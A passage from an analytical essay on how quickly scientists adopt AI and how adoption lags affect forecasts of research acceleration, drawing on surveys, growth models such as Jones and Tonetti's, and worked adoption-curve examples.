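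Patel's biologist with her microscope slides has this problem. If it took 40 hours of skilled work at $95 an hour to build a classifier for her slides, the setup would cost $3,800. Each hour of her own time that the classifier replaced would save $89, so she would break even after about 43 hours. That might be worthwhile if she looks at slides every week, but not for a single experiment. A more capable AI that learned the task from a few examples would remove most of the setup cost and also make adoption easier.

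### Hours, robots and coordination

Anthropic estimates that present AI can take over 27% to 52% of scientists' hours, but scientists have not shown that it can. Anthropic derived the range from a rough survey scale and an LLM's ratings of which tasks AI does well. The data on hours come from Althoff's *SciNet* (2026), which is also largely LLM-generated. If an LLM overrated AI on common tasks, the estimates would be too high in nearly every field.

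Scientists told Codreanu and colleagues that AI saves them seven hours a week, which allows a rough check. SciNet estimates that research takes up a little over a third of a researcher's working time, or about 15 hours of a 40-hour week. If all seven hours came from research and went back into it, a researcher would now do in 15 hours what used to take 22. Her research output would be almost 1.5 times what it was, which is within Anthropic's range. But if the saving was spread over everything she does, including teaching and email, her output would be only about 1.2 times what it was.

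The assumption that people will keep doing the physical work looks safer, at least for now. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people in only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

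Laboratories may automate sooner than the average workplace because they are controlled spaces. AI could also speed up progress in robotics itself, which would make past prices a poor guide to future ones. Even with no substitution, cutting physical work from 40% to 20% of a project's hours would raise the limit for laboratory sciences from 2.3 to 4.

Adding up tasks also leaves out the work of fitting them together. The economist Alex Imas and his co-authors argue that AI has to cross two thresholds, one for competence at individual tasks and another for coordination within firms, according to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026). Similarly, someone in a laboratory has to notice that a strange result means the samples were mislabelled, and then decide whether to repeat the experiment. AI might do every listed task well and still need a person for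 this.

### Better AI makes adoption more valuable

All three of Anthropic's scenarios assume full adoption, so the 16 combines the effects of much more capable AI and of everyone using it. We can separate the two effects by supposing that only half of a field's researchers use AI, while the others produce as much as before.

| Output of an AI user, compared with no AI | Average output if half use AI | Gain from full adoption |
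|---|---|---|
| 1.41 (chemistry, present AI) | 1.21 | 17% |
| 2.02 (statistics, present AI) | 1.51 | 34% |
| 8 | 4.5 | 78% |
| 16 | 8.5 | 88% |

If only half of statisticians used AI, replacing present AI with a version that did all their work would raise average output more than fivefold. Getting the other half to use present AI would raise it by a third. Even in chemistry, automating all the non-physical work would add about 87% if half of chemists used AI, compared with 17% from getting all chemists to use present AI. More capable AI therefore has the larger potential, but these gains require AI that can do every non-physical task in the field, whereas full adoption needs no new technology.

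The better AI becomes, the more a field loses when researchers don't use it, but the share who already use it limits the percentage gain from full adoption. If half of researchers already use AI, full adoption can at most double average output, however capable the AI is. If 90% use it, full adoption can add at most about 11%.

Half of a field would also be unlikely to keep working without AI while their colleagues produced 16 times as much. Many would adopt it, and funders would probably move money away from those who didn't. In fields that need no laboratory, an AI company could also do the research itself.

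## What follows for forecasts of the pace of discovery?

Forecasts of AI's effect on discovery differ partly because they are about different events. Some predict when AI will be able to do research as well as people can, and others predict when it will affect medicine or the economy. Adoption comes between these events, so it matters much more to the second kind of forecast. Most forecasters don't estimate how long adoption will take, and one detailed economic model assumes that it is instant.

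### A century of biology in ten years

Dario Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years implies research about ten times as fast as today's. In the passage that Agrawal and colleagues quote, he counts from when "powerful AI" exists, which he thought could be as early as 2026 or much later. He forecasts a century of progress within "a few years" of that point, which leaves little time for scientists to adopt the technology.

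Suppose that biologists with powerful AI work ten times as fast as those without it. If everyone adopted it at once, they would make 50 years of progress in 5 years. If the share of users instead rose steadily from zero to 100% over ten years, the same progress would take about 9.5 years, and 100 years of progress would take 14.5 years instead of 10. So even a ten-year adoption period would delay the progress Amodei forecasts by only about four and a half years.

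A smaller speed-up would delay the forecast progress more. In the most ambitious of Anthropic's scenarios, laboratory sciences produce only 3 to 4 times as much as without AI, even with full adoption. At that rate, 50 years of progress would take about 13 to 17 years, and 100 years would take 25 to 33. However, the scenario assumes a fixed budget. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), the essay containing the forecast, Amodei also expects AI to invent better laboratory methods that could get more out of each experiment.

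A forecast also depends on what counts as progress. Hospitals and regulators greatly affect the date of a cure if it counts only when patients can get it, but not if it counts as soon as someone finds it.

### When AI companies automate their own research

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. That milestone is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

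Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. From this, they calculate that AI itself has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

Their date depends on the method. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027, while extending staff's reported productivity gains gives mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate, and a later date when they also require those futures to show a slower pace in May 2026.

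Adoption by the rest of the world hardly affects this forecast. The forecast is about what AI will be able to do, so it could still be right even if a bank went without AI until 2040. Adoption inside AI companies does affect it, because two of the methods extend trends in how much AI helps staff or how much of their work it has taken over. If staff were slow to use what AI could already do, these trends would understate AI's capability.

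In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had also considered AI companies' revenue as a guide to when AI will automate coding. Revenue depends even more directly on adoption, because a capable model earns less when customers are slow to buy it, which makes it look less capable than it is.

The AI 2027 forecasts have a mixed record. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July they put it closer to 75%. But METR's estimate implies that AI's speedup of AI research is five months ahead of the scenario.

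Effects on society seem harder to predict. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group, wrote an essay about what 2026 would look like. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, he was remarkably accurate about the technology but conceded that his predictions about its social effects had generally pointed in the wrong direction. This is only one essay, described by people who disagree with him, but it fits the view that adoption is harder to forecast than capability.

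### What scientists expect

OpenAI asked scientists how long an important discovery in their field would take with AI if it would take ten years without it. Of the 250 who answered, 97.6% expected it sooner, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). Their estimates of the time saved varied widely.

| When the discovery would come | Share of scientists |
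|---|---|
| 7 to 10 years sooner | 21.6% |
| 3 to 6 years sooner | About 50% |
| Less than 3 years sooner | About 26% |
| No sooner | About 2% |

The typical respondent therefore expected the discovery to take 4 to 7 years, which means research would go about 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast. AI seems to speed up research much less than that now. If scientists save seven hours a week, as those in Google's survey said they do, a ten-year project would take about eight and a half years. To reach seven years or less, OpenAI's respondents must have expected better AI, more use of it, or better choices about what to study, but their answers don't distinguish among these.

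Mathematicians and statisticians were the most optimistic. Zhidx reports that 31% of them expected the discovery within three years, compared with 28% of computer scientists and 10% of engineers. The engineers' lower figure makes sense, because they usually have to build and test things.

In 224 written answers, OpenAI found 367 reasons for expecting faster discovery. Of these, 52% were about finishing tasks faster and 23% were about finding more promising questions. If most of the gain comes from doing the same tasks faster, the tasks that don't speed up limit it, as Amdahl's law describes. Better questions could raise research productivity even if every experiment took as long as before.

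The same scientists named up to three things that limited their work. EconoTimes reports that 51.8% chose a lack of time or staff, 43.8% a lack of funding, and 25.5% difficulty in validating or reproducing results. AI could help most with the lack of time or staff. Cheaper analysis might also make a grant go further, but labs would still need money for equipment such as microscopes.

These scientists had applied for free access to ChatGPT, so they were probably more hopeful than others. People are also often poor at forecasting their own field. The survey is better evidence of how much colleagues disagree than of when discoveries will come.

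### Why some forecasters expect decades

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's effects will take decades, but they decline to give dates for particular changes. In the *Guide*, they say that when people ask what the world will look like in 2027, they answer that it will be much like 2025. They call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, because people can choose how to use AI. Combining the two is reasonable in advice to policymakers, but it makes the forecast hard to score.

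The *Guide* also argued that AI researchers were nowhere close to building AI that improves itself. METR's finding a year later makes that look too confident. The finding does not refute the forecast of decades, because that forecast depends on obstacles outside AI, such as institutions that can't agree to change. The *Guide*'s example is American air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks.

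Forecasters who expect long delays usually cite economic history. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), Paul David noted that in 1899, seventeen years after Edison opened his first central stations, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took another two decades to reach about half. Annual productivity growth in manufacturing then rose by about five percentage points in the 1920s, and David linked about half of that increase to the spread of electric motors.

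Factory owners had a good reason to wait. Their steam engines still worked, and many could switch cheaply only when they had to build a new factory anyway.

Computers are a second comparison. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson pointed out that a firm adopting a general technology first spends heavily on training, software and new ways of working. Official statistics count the cost of this but not most of what it creates. Productivity therefore seems to fall at first, then rises when the investment pays off, so its graph looks like a J. After adjusting for such investments linked to computers and software, they estimated that American productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed.

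The same could happen in a laboratory. Suppose ten researchers produce ten results a year, and two of them spend a year building AI tools for the group. Output falls to eight that year. If the two then return to research and the tools make everyone 30% more productive, output rises to 13. A forecaster who looked only at the first year would conclude that AI reduces output.

Paper counts show no such dip so far. Scientists who began writing with LLMs posted more papers soon afterwards, probably because drafting with ChatGPT takes little preparation. A dip is more likely when a laboratory rebuilds its experiments around AI.

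Comparisons between countries show the longest delays. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over nearly two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though they adopted newer technologies faster. Differences in these lags explained at least a quarter of the differences in income per person. In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries had been catching up in how soon they adopted technologies but falling further behind in how much they used them. The same could happen with AI in science if laboratories everywhere have access but only some use it for much of their work.

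Scientists could adopt AI faster than factories switched from steam to electricity, because a historian, for example, can start using an LLM without replacing any machinery. Scientists also compete to publish first, and students take new methods with them when they move to other laboratories. NMR, CRISPR and other scientific tools mostly spread within a few years once ordinary researchers could use them.

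But some parts of science could move more slowly. A factory makes the same product thousands of times, so its managers soon learn whether a new process works, whereas a research group may do a particular experiment only once. It may also be committed to a method it promised a funder four years ago. So 45 years is a poor guide to when physicists will use LLMs, but a delay of a decade or more is plausible where regulators and hospitals also have to change.

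### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026) also expect slow change, but slow adoption isn't the reason. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, they treat the economy as a large set of tasks, each of which people or machines can do. Leaving out differences in the importance of tasks, total output Y is:

Y = Z × (average of Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here Yᵢ is the output of one task, σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and Z covers other sources of productivity. They set σ at 0.3, which makes tasks weak links.

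In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms automate a task as soon as machines can do it more cheaply than people. Machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people, so a task improves faster once machines do it. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, productivity growth in American private business up to 2023 would have been 87% lower.

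In the model used to look ahead, research improves both machines and people, and automation speeds up research. But ideas get harder to find. With the model's numbers, each time the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as much research to keep ideas growing at the same rate. The model is then applied to two possible futures.

| | Machines improve as in business generally | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
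|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 percentage points | 9.5 percentage points |
| Economic growth | From 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075 | From 4.2% a year to over 6% by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Infinite income is impossible, but in the model it means that growth accelerates without limit once machines can do every task. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve. In the slower scenario, this 3% limit makes almost no visible difference for 75 years.

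The model also gives a surprisingly small answer to a simpler question. Suppose AI suddenly does tasks worth a share s of the economy perfectly and without limit, while the amount of all other work stays the same. Output then rises by a factor of:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI does half of the work people are paid for, which makes s about a third. With their σ of 0.3, output rises by less than 20%. With a σ of 0.5, it rises by 50%, and with 0.75 it more than triples. So even if Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will soon be able to do all white-collar work, the immediate effect on the economy could be modest.

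However, this calculation assumes that people who lose tasks to AI don't take up other work. A chemist who no longer has to write code can spend that time on experiments, so the calculation probably understates the gain to research.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) illustrates a weak link with a computer that does a calculation very fast while a person still has to decide which hypothesis to test. He concludes that growth will accelerate only after AI takes over the vast majority of such steps. Amodei's forecast is much easier to believe if AI soon does nearly all of them.

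Adding an adoption lag would slow growth in the model further. But the model's estimates may already include delays in adopting earlier machines. If firms took ten years to buy a machine that was already cheaper than workers, the machine would appear in the model to have become cheaper ten years later than it did. AI that spread faster than earlier machines could then raise growth above these forecasts, even if the technology itself improved no faster.

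The historical estimates are also sensitive to how many tasks firms had automated, which Jones and Tonetti estimated using ChatGPT's Deep Research. If the true rate was half as high, their minimum estimate of machines' yearly lead in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The slower future in the table therefore depends heavily on an uncertain automation rate.

### How much slow adoption costs

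To see how a lag affects a forecast, suppose a tool doubles the output of everyone who uses it and never improves. If a is the share of researchers who use it, average output is 1 + a times what it would be without the tool. In one field the share rises from 10% to 90% over 5 years, and in another the same rise takes 20 years.

Adoption tends to start slowly, speed up and then level off, which makes an S-shaped curve. A standard formula for it is:

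a = 1/(1 + 9 × 81^(−t/T))

Here t is the number of years since the share was 10%, and T is the time it takes to reach 90%.

| Year | Output if adoption takes 5 years | Output if adoption takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 1.61 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 1.79 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 1.90 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 1.96 | 1.29 |
| 7 | 1.98 | 1.34 |
| 8 | 1.99 | 1.39 |
| 9 | 2.00 | 1.45 |
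| 10 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 15 | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 1.90 |

After five years, the tool seems to have almost doubled output in the first field but raised it by only a quarter in the second. Someone who didn't know the adoption rates might conclude that the tool is poorly suited to the second field. The gap between the fields is largest around year 6 and then closes.

Both fields end up producing twice as much per year as they did without the tool. Slow adoption delays this gain without reducing its eventual size. But the slower field produces about 20% less over the first 20 years, and its total stock of results stays about four years behind the other field's.

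The difference in yearly output can last if AI keeps improving. Suppose each year's AI makes its users 20% more productive than the last, and one field always uses AI that is three years old. A field that uses the newest AI then produces about 1.7 times as much every year, even though the slower field reaches each level of output only three years later.

Companies update chatbots for everyone at once, so a field is unlikely to fall behind like this just because its scientists are slow to install new versions. The lag is more likely to return when a new capability requires a new way of working, as coding agents did for social scientists who already used chatbots.

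Early gains can also lead to further gains. If AI helps a biologist invent a better way to read DNA this year, thousands of others can use it in their research next year. A delay then sets research back by more than the four years in the example, which assumes that no result helps produce another.

### Signs to watch for

Tests of what AI can do won't settle the argument about adoption. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, estimated the chance that AI would progress three times as fast for two years before 2029. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. When the superforecasters assumed that AI would beat people at month-long, open-ended research projects, their median rose to 18%, close to the experts'.

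The two groups still disagreed strongly about the effects on society. Even when both assumed a threefold acceleration, the experts thought extreme changes, such as world energy use doubling in a year, were much more likely than the superforecasters did. The numbers are rough because there were so few participants. Still, it seems that people can agree about capability and expect very different results from it, so forecasters also need evidence from laboratories.

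Some findings should make them give adoption more weight:

- AI can do month-long projects well, but scientists rarely ask it to. Requests to carry out research from start to finish made up only 0.4% of the scientific messages in OpenAI's study.
- AI's ideas succeed as often as scientists' own when someone tests them, but few reach published papers. Chris Liao, who co-wrote the study, says nobody yet knows how many do, according to Xu.
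- Laboratories that reorganised early stay well ahead of similar laboratories that have the same models and budgets.
- Scientists in poorer countries have the same access as those in richer ones but use AI for much less of their work.

Other findings should make them give it less weight:

- Fields where nearly everyone uses AI for most suitable tasks make no more discoveries than similar fields where half do.
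- Fewer scientists say they lack time or staff, while more say they lack funding or can't validate results.
- More scientists report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses than the 41% that Codreanu and colleagues found, and their laboratories run no more experiments than before.
- AI companies keep solving a field's main problems before its own researchers can use the models.
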